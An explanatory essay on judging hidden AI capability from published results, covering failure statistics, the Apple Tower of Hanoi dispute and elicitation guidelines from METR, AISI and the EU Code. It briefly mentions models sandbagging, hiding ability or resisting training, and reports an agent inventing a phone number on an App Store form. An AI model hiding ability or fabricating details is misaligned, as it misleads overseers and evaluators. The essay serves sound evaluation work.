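Suppose a model scores 55% on a benchmark, but would score 40% if it couldn't look up answers. The 55% overstates its reliability. But if the model has a 40% chance of solving every task on each attempt, and a user lets it try five times and can recognise a right answer, it will succeed on 1 − 0.6^5, or about 92%, of tasks, so the 55% greatly understates the best case. A bank needs to know the model's reliability before letting it answer customers, but if the bank is worried about hackers it also needs to know the best case, because an attacker can try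 repeatedly and needs only one success.

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested how well agents could choose the next experiment, given the records of 20 biology projects. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the grading criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, so a test of interpretation would overstate how well they could plan research. One-sentence hints showed that they already had the knowledge, so the 40% understates what they could do with guidance from an expert who knew which hint to give. The scores may also be somewhat low because the company behind the test reworked tasks that were too easy and graded the agents against the laboratory's decisions, which may not have been the only good choices.

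Common claims about AI tend to go wrong in predictable directions:

| Claim | What it is about | Likelier error | Usual causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No model can do this" | What AI can ever do | Too pessimistic | Small budget, weak harness, old model, faulty task |
| "A model has done this" | What AI can ever do | Too optimistic | Leaked answer, cheating, unreported human help |
| "The model gets this right 80% of the time" | What AI usually does | Too optimistic | Looking up answers, training on similar tasks, tidy test conditions |
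| "It beats experts, so it will help beginners" | What AI helps people do | Too optimistic | Users ask poor questions and miss wrong answers |
| "A trial found no benefit" | What AI helps people do | Too pessimistic | Too few successes, inexperienced users, models since improved |

There are exceptions. A reliability score can be too low when faulty tests reject correct work, as on SWE-bench Verified. A trial can also overstate how much AI helps if its participants are better prepared than ordinary users. Everyone in the biology trial had four hours of training in using language models, probably more than most people get.

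## How to judge hidden capability from a published result

Readers usually can't rerun a paper's test, but the methods section often has enough detail to judge how much weight a reported failure deserves. If that detail is missing, its absence is a reason for caution.

### What to ask about a failure

When a paper reports that a model can't do something, a reader can work through these questions in order. The early ones take a minute and sometimes settle the matter.

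1. Which model did the researchers test, and when? If it was well behind the best model of its day, the result is weak evidence about what AI can do now.
2. What budget, tools and number of attempts did the model have? The useful comparison is with what someone who badly wanted the task done would provide. If the paper gives no token limit, the reader shouldn't assume it was generous.
3. Was the score still rising when the test stopped? If so, the researchers measured only part of what the model could do in that setup. A flat curve needs checking too, because McFadyen and colleagues warn that a limit on turns or a timeout can produce one. They reran every attempt that hit their own 90-minute limit on a single response.
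4. Why did the attempts fail, according to the transcripts? If the model had everything it needed and finished with a wrong answer, that counts against it. A crashed tool or an answer cut off halfway is little evidence either way.
5. Did the model ever succeed, even rarely? One honest success in fifty shows that the ability exists and that reliability is the problem.
6. Has anyone with more resources tried again? On *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), a set of 20 kinds of logic puzzle, three kinds had defeated every model. Leading models then solved puzzles of all three kinds when they could make moves, check the board for broken rules and correct themselves.

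If a paper doesn't report the budget or examine the failures, its result should change the reader's mind very little.

### What a run of failures rules out

Suppose a model fails all n independent attempts at a task. If its true success rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

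| Attempts, all failed | Upper bound on success rate | Shortcut (3/n) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | – |
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |

Twenty failures are therefore still consistent with a success rate of about 14%. At that rate, another twenty attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

The attempts must be independent and at the same task. If a model fails 100 different tasks once each, its average success rate on tasks of that kind is probably below 3%, but a single failure at any one task shows only that its success rate on that task is probably below 95%. Repeating a run with the randomness switched off adds almost no information, because the model gives nearly the same answer every time.

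The bound also applies only to the setup the researchers tested. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested OpenAI's o4-mini on a puzzle in which 13 red and 13 blue checkers must swap places along a row, which takes 195 moves. The researchers supplied the winning strategy, asked for one move at a time and took a vote among several answers at each step. The model failed in all 50 runs, so its success rate in that setup was probably below 5.8%.

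They then had the model predict eight moves ahead whenever the answers disagreed, from both the current position and the previous one, and the software took a vote among those predictions. With this change, the same model solved the puzzle in 76% of runs, using about 7 million tokens per solution instead of 1.5 million.

More votes in the original setup wouldn't have helped. On a few steps o4-mini was wrong more than half the time, so extra votes would only have made the wrong answer more certain to win. The usual mistake was leaving out one checker when copying a long row of the same colour.

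### How far a failure should lower the estimate

The upper bound doesn't reflect whether the setup was any good, but Bayes' rule can take that into account. Let π be the probability, before the test, that the model has the ability, and q the chance that a model with the ability would fail the test anyway. If a model without the ability always fails, then after a failure

probability of ability = πq / (πq + 1 − π).

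Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some capability, and that a model without it would always fail the test. If a capable model would fail a weak test 70% of the time, a failure lowers the reader's estimate to 0.35/0.85, or 41%. If a capable model would fail a strong test only 10% of the time, a failure lowers the estimate to 0.05/0.55, or 9%. A paper would report a failure in both cases, but the failure on the strong test should change the reader's estimate much more.

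Papers don't report q, so the reader has to estimate it from the setup. Suppose the 70% comes from a 60% chance that the token limit is too low for any model to finish, and a 25% chance that a capable model fails even when the limit is high enough. Then q = 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.7. The table shows how further information would change the estimate.

| What the reader learns | q | Probability of ability |
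|---|---|---|
| The model failed once | 70% | 41% |
| It failed five times | 60% | 38% |
| It failed once, and the token limit was too low for any model | 100% | 50% |
| It failed once, and the token limit was high enough | 25% | 20% |
| It failed five times, and the token limit was high enough | 0.1% | 0.1% |

If the token limit might explain the first failure, four more failures barely change the estimate, because a limit that is too low would make every attempt fail. A reader who treated the five failures as independent would calculate 0.7^5, or 17%, for q and wrongly conclude that the probability had fallen to 14%. Checking whether the limit was high enough is far more informative than repeating the test.

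The 0.1% is too confident for real use because it assumes the reader has thought of every obstacle. Allowing a 5% chance of an unnoticed obstacle would keep the estimate at about 5%. The starting estimate also matters. A reader who starts at 90% because the model already does similar tasks well would end at 86% after the weak test and 47% after the strong one.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

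In June 2025, researchers at Apple published a widely reported claim about the limits of reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles that can be made gradually larger. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with N disks takes at least 2^N − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight.

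The models had to write out every move without tools, and a single wrong move failed the attempt. The researchers took 25 samples at each size and allowed Claude and DeepSeek up to 64,000 tokens. Claude solved the five-disk puzzle nearly every time, but accuracy collapsed at around eight disks. Beyond a certain size, the models wrote less reasoning even though they had plenty of tokens left, and giving them the solution algorithm didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

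Lawsen (2025) replied the same month in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which Claude Opus largely wrote, pointing out that some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there. With a boat that holds three, this is impossible for six or more pairs, but the Apple team had scored the models as failing. The team dropped those cases from a revised version. In their response to critics, they explained that larger groups need a bigger boat, which changes the puzzle, but didn't plainly admit that the original cases were unsolvable.

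Lawsen also argued that models fail on large Tower of Hanoi puzzles because the answers are too long. The calculation in an early version put the 64,000-token limit at six or seven disks, close to where the models failed. But this assumed that a model rewrites its whole list of moves at every step. If it writes each move once, at about 10 tokens per move, there is room for 12 disks. Eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens, so the limit can't explain failures there. In the corrected version, Lawsen argues instead that models choose to stop early. But a model that was only saving space would have left a correct, unfinished list, and in the eight-disk puzzle the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50.

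Small random slips don't explain the collapse either. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would solve 8% of eight-disk puzzles, but it would also fail 27% of five-disk ones, and Claude was nearly perfect at five disks. If that means a 95% success rate, the same error rate per move would still give 66% at eight disks. The actual drop was much steeper, so individual moves must have become harder in the larger puzzles.

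Lawsen instead asked several models to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They did so with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though he says he ran too few trials for firm statistics. Writing out all 32,767 moves would have taken about 330,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues object that such programs are standard and probably in the training data, so producing one is poor evidence of reasoning. That is a fair objection, but the models could still solve the puzzle for someone who only needed the solution.

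Other researchers then tested these explanations. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, which removed any problem with long answers. The model still failed consistently when the puzzle had about eight or more disks, and they ran ten trials at each size.

In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2025), Su, Marques and colleagues had models make each move through a tool that blocked illegal moves and showed the new position. With the tool, the models failed on smaller puzzles than when they wrote the whole solution at once, and they often went in loops. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers ran each setting only once and tested the reasoning versions only without the tool.

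A more elaborate setup gave a completely different result. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, reported a solution for 20 disks, over a million moves, without a mistake. Their software asked a small model without reasoning for one move at a time, discarded answers with warning signs such as bad formatting, and kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead. If the model is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, then

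chance that the vote picks the wrong move = 1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^k).

At p = 99%, a lead of three votes gives about one error in a million moves, which leaves a 34% chance of finishing the whole puzzle correctly. A lead of four raises that chance to 99%. The method works only if the right move is the most common answer at every step, which is why it failed on the checkers puzzle, another of Apple's four.

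| How the model had to solve the Tower of Hanoi | Result |
|---|---|
| Write every move in one answer | Collapse at around 8 disks |
| Write a few moves per request | Consistent failure from about 8 disks |
| Make each move with a tool and see the new position | Failure on smaller puzzles than with one long answer |
| Write a program that prints the moves | Success at 15 disks, in a few trials |
| Write one move per request, with voting | Success at 20 disks |

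Apple observed that reasoning models of early 2025 made mistakes in long sequences of simple moves well before they ran out of space. That finding still holds up, but its claims about River Crossing mostly don't. The models Apple tested failed even with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, but Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with puzzles of that size, so the failure was specific to certain models.

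A system built on small models has now made a million correct moves, which also makes the suggestion of a fundamental barrier much weaker. Apple's researchers could fairly answer that no model did the whole task alone, because software divided up the work and counted the votes. The newest model in these experiments was GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting, so the results don't settle whether a model could do the whole task alone today.

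A careful reader could have seen signs in the Apple results that the models might be more capable than they appeared. The models were tested with only one answer format and no tools. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its eight-disk attempts under normal settings but failed at that size with randomness switched off. Where a model failed all 25 samples, the upper bound on its success rate was still 11%.

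### When "it was under-elicited" becomes an excuse

No failed test can disprove a claim of hidden capability if the claim is only that a model could do something "with the right setup". Believers can blame the failure on a poor prompt or harness, and there is always another setup to try.

A claim of hidden capability becomes testable when its supporters name a budget and the obstacle that held the model back. If output length explained the failures in the Apple dispute, shorter requests should have fixed them. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues shortened the requests and the model still failed, which counts against that explanation even though a different setup later worked. It also helps if supporters state a success rate. If they claim that a model would succeed at least 20% of the time in a particular harness at $100 per run, 14 failures in a row would be good evidence against the claim,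 because the chance of that would be at most 0.8^14, or 4.4%.

A plateau is evidence against hidden capability if performance stays flat over a wide range, such as a tenfold increase in tokens, and no turn limit or timeout explains it. Failed strong attempts by several teams are better evidence if the teams used different harnesses, because they are less likely to share an unnoticed obstacle. If a capable model has a 10% chance of failing each strong test, two independent failures lower a reader's estimate that the model is capable from 50% to about 1%. The second failure adds little evidence if both teams used the same faulty harness.

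Failed fine-tuning on plenty of good examples is better evidence still, provided that the model didn't resist the training.

Researchers can also test the parts of a task separately. Pushkin and Abbé gave o4-mini the correct move in the checkers puzzle and asked it only to write down the new position. Its mistakes on this step accounted for nearly all of its failures under voting. Predicting several moves ahead overcame this apparent limit, so even a failure on one part of a task isn't conclusive evidence of a hard limit.

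How much evidence is enough depends on the decision. A firm has good reason not to buy a model that has only a 10% chance of being able to do the job, but a safety team can't dismiss a 10% chance that a model can break into a power company's network.

### The same questions for a success

A claim that a model has done something needs the same checks. The reader should ask which model did it, what help it had, how many attempts the developer made and whether the transcripts show the model doing the work.

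Suppose again that the reader starts at 50%, and that a model with the ability passes 30% of the time. If a model without the ability would pass 1% of the time, through a leak or a faulty scorer, a success raises the estimate to 97%. If it would pass 10% of the time, a success raises the estimate only to 75%. If it would also pass 30% of the time, a success leaves the estimate at 50%.

Unreported attempts weaken the evidence further. If the developer made 100 independent attempts and announced the one that worked, even the model with a 1% chance of success per attempt had a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A capable model would almost certainly have succeeded too, so the result supports 61% confidence that the model is capable, not 97%.

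The successes in the Apple dispute need the same scrutiny. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved River Crossing with 100 pairs, which Dellibarda Varela and colleagues count among its highly complex tasks. But they used a boat for four, so two pairs can cross together, one pair can row back, and this can repeat until everyone is across. Every actor stays with their own agent, so the puzzle's rule is never broken. The solution takes 197 crossings but hardly any planning. Five pairs with a boat for three is a far better test of planning, and the model did worst on it.

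The million-move solution is strong evidence that voting can make a small model extremely reliable. But Meyerson and colleagues divided the task into steps before the model started, and they say that automating that division is an open problem. Their result is therefore much weaker evidence that the model could organise a long job itself.

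## How to test whether a result reflects the best a model can do

Someone who can run the tests can keep improving the setup until nothing more helps or the money runs out, and then report how far they got, rather than guess how much a weak setup held the model back. Several organisations have published instructions for doing this.

### Guidelines and rules so far

METR published early guidelines in March 2024 in which the evaluator first fixes the obvious problems, then sorts the remaining failures by how easily further work would remove them. METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only" because it hadn't yet run a full evaluation this way.

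AISI's protocol is a checklist for its own researchers. It covers setting a baseline, running a pilot study, keeping test data out of training, and "detecting and fixing egregious failures". AISI treats the more intuitive parts of the work as norms that are still changing.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to being law. Companies can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they may choose another way. Enforcement of the underlying rules was due to begin on 2 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises Appendix 3.2 of the Code as requiring signatories to use "at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods". These methods must minimise both weak elicitation and deception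 by the model, and match both what likely misusers could do and the developer's expected uses of the model.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* chapter (2025) applies only to models that pose a systemic risk, meaning harm on a very large scale. Its general principle allows a less advanced method only if that method can conclusively rule out the risk. A standard like "state of the art" rises as methods improve, which suits a fast-moving field, but companies and regulators will have to argue about what it means at any given time.

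The newest guidance is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the EU, the UK and the US. It builds on a draft from the American standards agency NIST, which invited comments until 31 March in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The Network's guidance mainly covers tests that a computer can score without an agent. For agents, it still refers evaluators to other work, including the example protocol that METR published with its 2024 guidelines.

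### The test, step by step

Put together, the guidelines suggest eight steps.

| Step | Gap it narrows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim | Readers taking a result to mean more or less than it does | Whether the tasks fit the claim |
| 2. Use the strongest model, without refusals | Outdated models and blocked answers | Models the evaluator can't get |
| 3. Raise the budget until the score stops rising | Too little compute | Plateaus caused by the harness |
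| 4. Try several harnesses and fine-tuning, tuned on separate tasks | Weak elicitation and some sandbagging | Methods nobody tried |
| 5. Read transcripts and classify failures | Bugs, accidental obstacles and cheating | Mistaken classifications |
| 6. Have another team try to beat the score | The first team's blind spots | Blind spots that both teams share |
| 7. Add a margin | Improvements after the test | Larger improvements than expected |
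| 8. Report everything | Missing settings | Weaknesses in the test itself |

Evaluators should write down what the model is supposed to do, how often and at what cost before they test it. Otherwise, people may judge the same result against different claims, as in an example from Kapoor and colleagues. Anthropic had agents write a C compiler, a program that turns code into instructions a computer can run, for about $20,000. It compiled the Linux kernel, but its output was less efficient than that of GCC, the standard compiler, even with GCC's optimisations switched off. Enthusiasts saw months of expert work done in days, while critics saw a poor compiler. The experiment was much stronger evidence that agents can build a working compiler than that they can replace a compiler engineer.

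**The model.** If several versions are available, METR says to use the one that performs best, or to justify testing only some of them. Evaluators can learn little about a model's ability from a refusal, so they need a version that doesn't refuse, or permission to train the refusals away. METR also suggests checking that a new model isn't noticeably worse than its predecessors at basics such as following instructions and using tools. If it is, the setup is probably at fault. These steps don't help with a model that the developer keeps to itself.

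**The budget.** AISI is working on a "minimum informative budget", which is roughly the smallest budget at which a model's reach, meaning the hardest tasks it can solve, has stopped rising. AISI is still defining it. Suppose an evaluator counts a task as within reach if the model solves it in at least two of five runs, and gets these results on 30 tasks:

| Token budget | Tasks within reach |
|---|---|
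| 1 million | 6 |
| 5 million | 11 |
| 15 million | 14 |
| 50 million | 14 |

The minimum informative budget is then about 15 million tokens. One set of runs at 50 million is enough to fill in the whole table, as long as the evaluator records when each success occurred. But the evaluator had to use well over 15 million tokens per run to learn that 15 million was enough. The figure applies only to this model, harness and set of tasks, and a newer model might still be improving at 50 million.

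**Harnesses and training.** METR has evaluators improve the setup on a development set of tasks and measure the result on a separate test set. They fix every trivial problem on the development set, then work through the main types of failure. They can stop once they have dealt with all of these, or with the top five if new types keep appearing. If the model then scores, say, 60% on the development set and 35% on the test set, they have probably fitted the setup too closely to the development tasks. METR suggests trying a less specialised setup to see whether the extra tuning is lowering the test score.

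The International Network wants scoring to be the same for every model, but allows prompts and settings to differ when the aim is to find each model's best performance. Evaluators should record what they changed, why, and how the score moved, because, as *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out, a pass rate alone doesn't show what more engineering would gain. For example, a development score that went from 30% to 41%, 46% and 47% over four weeks suggests that the team was running out of ideas, whereas a ten-point rise in the last week would suggest that it stopped too soon.

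Fine-tuning belongs in this step too. It can recover ability that a model is hiding, although it can also teach the model something new.

**The failures.** AISI notes that pass rates show how often agents fail but not why. METR sorts failures into three types:

- Spurious failures have an easy fix that would help on almost any task. For example, the harness cuts off the end of the instructions, or the model submits an answer without checking it despite having plenty of tokens left.
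- Real failures have no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical idea.
- Trade-offs have a fix that helps here but might hurt elsewhere. An agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, but telling it to check less could cause mistakes on other tasks.

A careful non-expert can usually spot a spurious failure caused by the model's habits. Such failures also tend to recur in the same direction, so a model that always underestimates how hard tasks are has a bad habit. Errors in both directions probably reflect poor judgement.

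When a run fails for a spurious reason, METR lets evaluators fix the problem and rerun the task, fix it and continue from there, or count the run as a success. Suppose that out of 100 runs, 40 succeed, 45 fail for real reasons and 15 fail for spurious ones. The raw score is 40%, and counting the 15 as successes raises it to 55%. If the evaluator reruns them and they succeed as often as the other 85 runs did, the score is about 47%. Counting them as successes takes less work and is the more cautious choice for a safety decision, but rerunning them gives a better estimate of what the model can do. METR's *Autonomy evals guide* warns that treating real failures as spurious makes the model look more capable than it is.

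Evaluators need to check the successes as well. METR wants specific evidence, such as long word-for-word quotation of a known solution, before they discard a high score as memorised. An unusually good score isn't enough, because an evaluator who wanted a low result could otherwise discard every surprising success.

METR asks evaluators to state that, as far as they know, no easy change would greatly raise the model's score. Ideally, a second team then tries to find such a change. That team should have a similar budget and build its own harness before it sees the first one. According to a wiki article on the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to use independent external evaluators unless the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. An outside evaluator that only repeats the company's own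 tests would not provide the check METR describes.

METR also suggests running the whole procedure on a model whose abilities are well known, and on a password-locked model. If the lock lowers the final score, the procedure can miss hidden ability.

Test results need a safety margin because a model may stay in use for a year or more while people build better tools for it. An outline of a company safety framework by METR (2025), based partly on the Code, includes "appropriate safety margins" for this reason. One way to set a margin is to look at how much earlier models' scores rose after release. Suppose a company will add safeguards if a model can do 60% of a set of dangerous tasks, and the first team reaches 45% and the second 52%. If better harnesses raised the previous model's score by 10 points in the year after its release, the company should plan for about 62% and add the safeguards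 now.

An evaluator should report the margin separately from the measured score, because the margin is a forecast. In this example, someone got the model to score 52%, while 62% is a guess about next year's score.

### What a reporting checklist can fix

For the last step, Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist for papers that test language models. They based it on the settings their audit looked for, including reasoning modes, tools, the harness, sampling temperature (how random the model's choices are) and prompt design. They offered version 1.2 as a candidate standard and opened it to public comment for 60 days.

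Medical researchers have several checklists. TRIPOD-LLM, for clinical prediction models that use language models, has 19 main items and 50 sub-items. But Gringras and Salahshoor argue that none of these checklists applies to the most common kind of study, in which researchers try an off-the-shelf model on a practical task without a clinical trial or a prediction model. Authors could use VERSIO-AI for these studies, alone or with another checklist. Gringras and Salahshoor want journal editors and reviewers to enforce it, and funders to make its use a condition of grants. They also built a web tool, FRONTIERLAG, that looks up a paper by its identifier and shows how the audit rated it.

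Better reporting would help readers a lot with the estimates in the previous section, because they could see whether the token limit or a missing tool might explain a failure. But it wouldn't make the test stronger. A team that gives an old model one attempt without tools, and says so clearly, follows the checklist but learns little about current AI. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that the checklist covers only what authors report, and that nobody can tell from a paper whether an unreported setting would have changed the result.

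Reporting rules might still improve tests indirectly. An author who has to write "reasoning: off" may wonder why, and so may a reviewer.

### Open-world evaluations

The eight steps work best on tasks that a computer can score and an evaluator can run hundreds of times. For other work, such as publishing an app or running a shop, Kapoor and colleagues recommend open-world evaluations, which use one or a few long tasks in real settings. People help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and evaluators read the logs closely instead of relying on a single score.

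In their first experiment, the team gave Claude Opus 4.6 a Mac, an email account and developer accounts, and told it to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They were less interested in the programming than in the certificates, forms, privacy policy and review required to publish it. They told Claude that this was a test and that they would count avoidable requests for help, but that it could freely hand over obstacles such as CAPTCHAs.

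The agent built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes. Apple approved the app ten days later. Team members stepped in five times, four of them for reasons unrelated to the agent's ability. For example, Apple blocks software from clicking on some security prompts, and the harness crashed once. In an ordinary benchmark, any of these problems might have counted as a failure.

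The whole run cost about $1,000, but development and submission took only $25. The agent spent the remaining $975 or so checking whether Apple had made a decision, which the team had set it to do every 5 minutes instead of the harness's usual 30. Partway through, without being told to, the agent delegated the checks to smaller helper agents and shortened its memory files, which cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3. Ten days at the original rate would have cost $8,400. The $1,000 total is therefore a very poor guide to what it costs an agent to make an app, and a spammer who wanted to submit hundreds would mainly care about the $25.

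The logs also showed problems that weren't visible from the result alone. When Apple's form asked for a phone number, the agent made one up instead of requesting it. Kapoor and colleagues think their own instructions may have encouraged this by making requests for help look bad. The finished app had a sound switch that did nothing, and its store picture had obvious formatting errors. Apple's approval was therefore good evidence that an agent could get through the process, but not of the app's quality.

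The method has serious weaknesses, most of which Kapoor and colleagues discuss:

- One run can't establish how often an agent would succeed, or which of two agents is better.
- Other researchers can't repeat the test exactly, because websites change and later agents may find descriptions of it online.
- Judging the work takes experts and a lot of their time.
- Logs can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, so reviewers will miss things. The team noticed the invented phone number only after the fact.
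- Human help makes it harder to say what the agent did by itself. Deciding that the harness crash wasn't the agent's fault was a judgement call.

An open-world evaluation is much better at showing that an ability exists than at showing that it doesn't. If the agent had failed, the team would have had only a detailed account of one failure. Two dry runs, which stopped short of submitting anything to Apple, reduced the risk that a trivial fault would spoil the result. The setup took about eight hours of work and $50.

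### A budget for one study

AISI's runs cost an average of about $10 each, with a limit of 50 million tokens, so we can estimate what the main steps would cost. Suppose a university group wants to know whether one model can do a certain kind of software task. It has 20 tasks for development and 30 for the final test.

| Part of the study | Runs | Cost at $10 per run | Cost at $60 per run |
|---|---|---|---|
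| Dry run on the development tasks | 20 | $200 | $1,200 |
| Four setups, two runs per development task | 160 | $1,600 | $9,600 |
| Three revisions of the best setup, two runs per task | 120 | $1,200 | $7,200 |
| Final test, five runs per task | 150 | $1,500 | $9,000 |
| Second team: its own four setups and final test | 310 | $3,100 | $18,600 |
| Total | 760 | $7,600 | $45,600 |

The last column uses the upper limit on what AISI paid for any single run, so it is a high estimate at those prices. Both columns are based on AISI's hacking tasks, and costs could be higher with a more expensive model or longer tasks. The table leaves out fine-tuning because its cost depends heavily on the model and on who writes the demonstrations.

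People's time may well cost more than the tokens. If half of the 300 final runs fail and a researcher spends 20 minutes reading each failed run, that takes 50 hours.

A small group could probably afford the $7,600 version with a modest grant. Without the second team, it would cost $4,500. A group with only $1,000 could buy 100 runs, enough to try four setups once each on 10 development tasks and then run the best setup five times on each of 12 test tasks. If the model failed all 12 test tasks, and they were a random sample, the group could say with 95% confidence that the model would solve fewer than about 22% of such tasks within five runs in that setup. That result would be useful and better than many published ones, but it wouldn't show that the model can't do this kind of work.

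When money is short, the group should usually cut the number of tasks before the token budget, because running thirty tasks wastes money if the budget is too small for any of them. Kapoor and colleagues point out that large samples are needed to measure average performance, but not to find out what an agent can do at its best.

Some tasks are too expensive for a small group. AISI notes that on MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens on work that would take an engineer weeks. At AISI's ceiling of $60 for 50 million tokens, that would cost up to $1,200. But Kapoor and colleagues list a web browser that the coding company Cursor built with agents, using about 3 billion tokens at a cost of $10,000 to $50,000. At those rates, 1 billion tokens would cost roughly $3,300 to $17,000, and five runs of a single task could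 use up the group's whole grant.

### Making good tests cheaper

Evaluators could skip most runs with large token budgets if they could predict the scores from smaller runs. The simplest method assumes that each tenfold increase in tokens adds the same number of points. A model that scores 20% with 1 million tokens and 32% with 10 million would then score 44% with 100 million. But its score could instead level off just after 10 million tokens and stay near 32%, and evaluators can't tell from the smaller runs which will happen.

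The group could check the forecast by running a few tasks at the full budget. Running 5 of its 30 tasks would cost a sixth as much as the full test, but each task would then be worth 20 percentage points, so the check could hardly distinguish 44% from 32%. Someone would have to test the forecasting method on data from many models and benchmarks before anyone relied on it. AISI says it is developing such methods, but lists the question as open. For now, a forecast can help a group decide where to spend its money, but it shouldn't replace the final test.

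The International Network likewise leaves open whether a lower-compute version of a test counts as good practice. It probably should if the evaluators have shown that it gives similar results to the full test for comparable models, though the results could still differ for a new model that makes better use of long runs.

Shared access would lower costs more predictably. Gringras and Salahshoor want funders to give researchers access to models, which would remove one reason to test a cheap old one. Kapoor and colleagues want developers to give outside evaluators early access and legal protection, because some safety tests could otherwise break the terms of service. They also published the full logs of their app experiment, so other researchers can look for things the team missed without paying for another run.

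Groups could also pool their elicitation work. In the budget above, comparing and revising setups costs $2,800. Ten groups testing the same model on similar tasks would spend $28,000 in total, much of it on finding the same bugs. AISI's researchers already avoid this by sharing successful and unsuccessful attempts with each other. If outside groups did the same, a new group could start from the best harness found so far and spend its money on the test itself.

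A single fault in the shared harness would spoil every group's results at once, so at least one group should build its own setup from scratch. The groups would also need to keep their test tasks private while sharing everything else, or the answers could end up in the next model's training data.

### The objection that no search proves a limit

No matter how many setups an evaluator tries, an untried one might work better. METR acknowledges this and gives the example of another team that tries 100 strategies and finds one that brings a large improvement within a week.

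A search by two teams can't rule out a large gain that thousands of users might find. Suppose the teams have tried 20 different strategies without such a gain. If the strategies are independent, the chance that a new one would bring a large gain is probably below 14%. But even if that chance is only 1%, another 100 strategies would have a 63% chance of including at least one that works.

According to METR, evaluators only need to vouch that they know of no approach that would predictably bring a large improvement, not prove that none exists. This is a reasonable standard, and people already accept similar ones for other products. Testing laboratories, for example, rate safes by how long they hold out against skilled people with particular tools. A shop owner can use a 30-minute rating to work out how quickly the guards have to arrive, even though the rating doesn't mean that nobody can open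 the safe.

A test of a model can support the same kind of statement, such as "two teams with $4,000 and a month each got no higher than 52%". Someone could show that statement to be misleading by spending $4,000 and reaching 70%. The statement is useful for judging what a user or attacker with similar resources could do, but much less useful for judging what a government could do or what the public will have worked out in two years.

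For those cases, evaluators have to rely on the margin and on retesting. METR suggests later comparing agents' actual performance with the earlier projection. If a company predicted that a model would reach 62% within a year but users got it to 75%, the company should use a larger margin next time.
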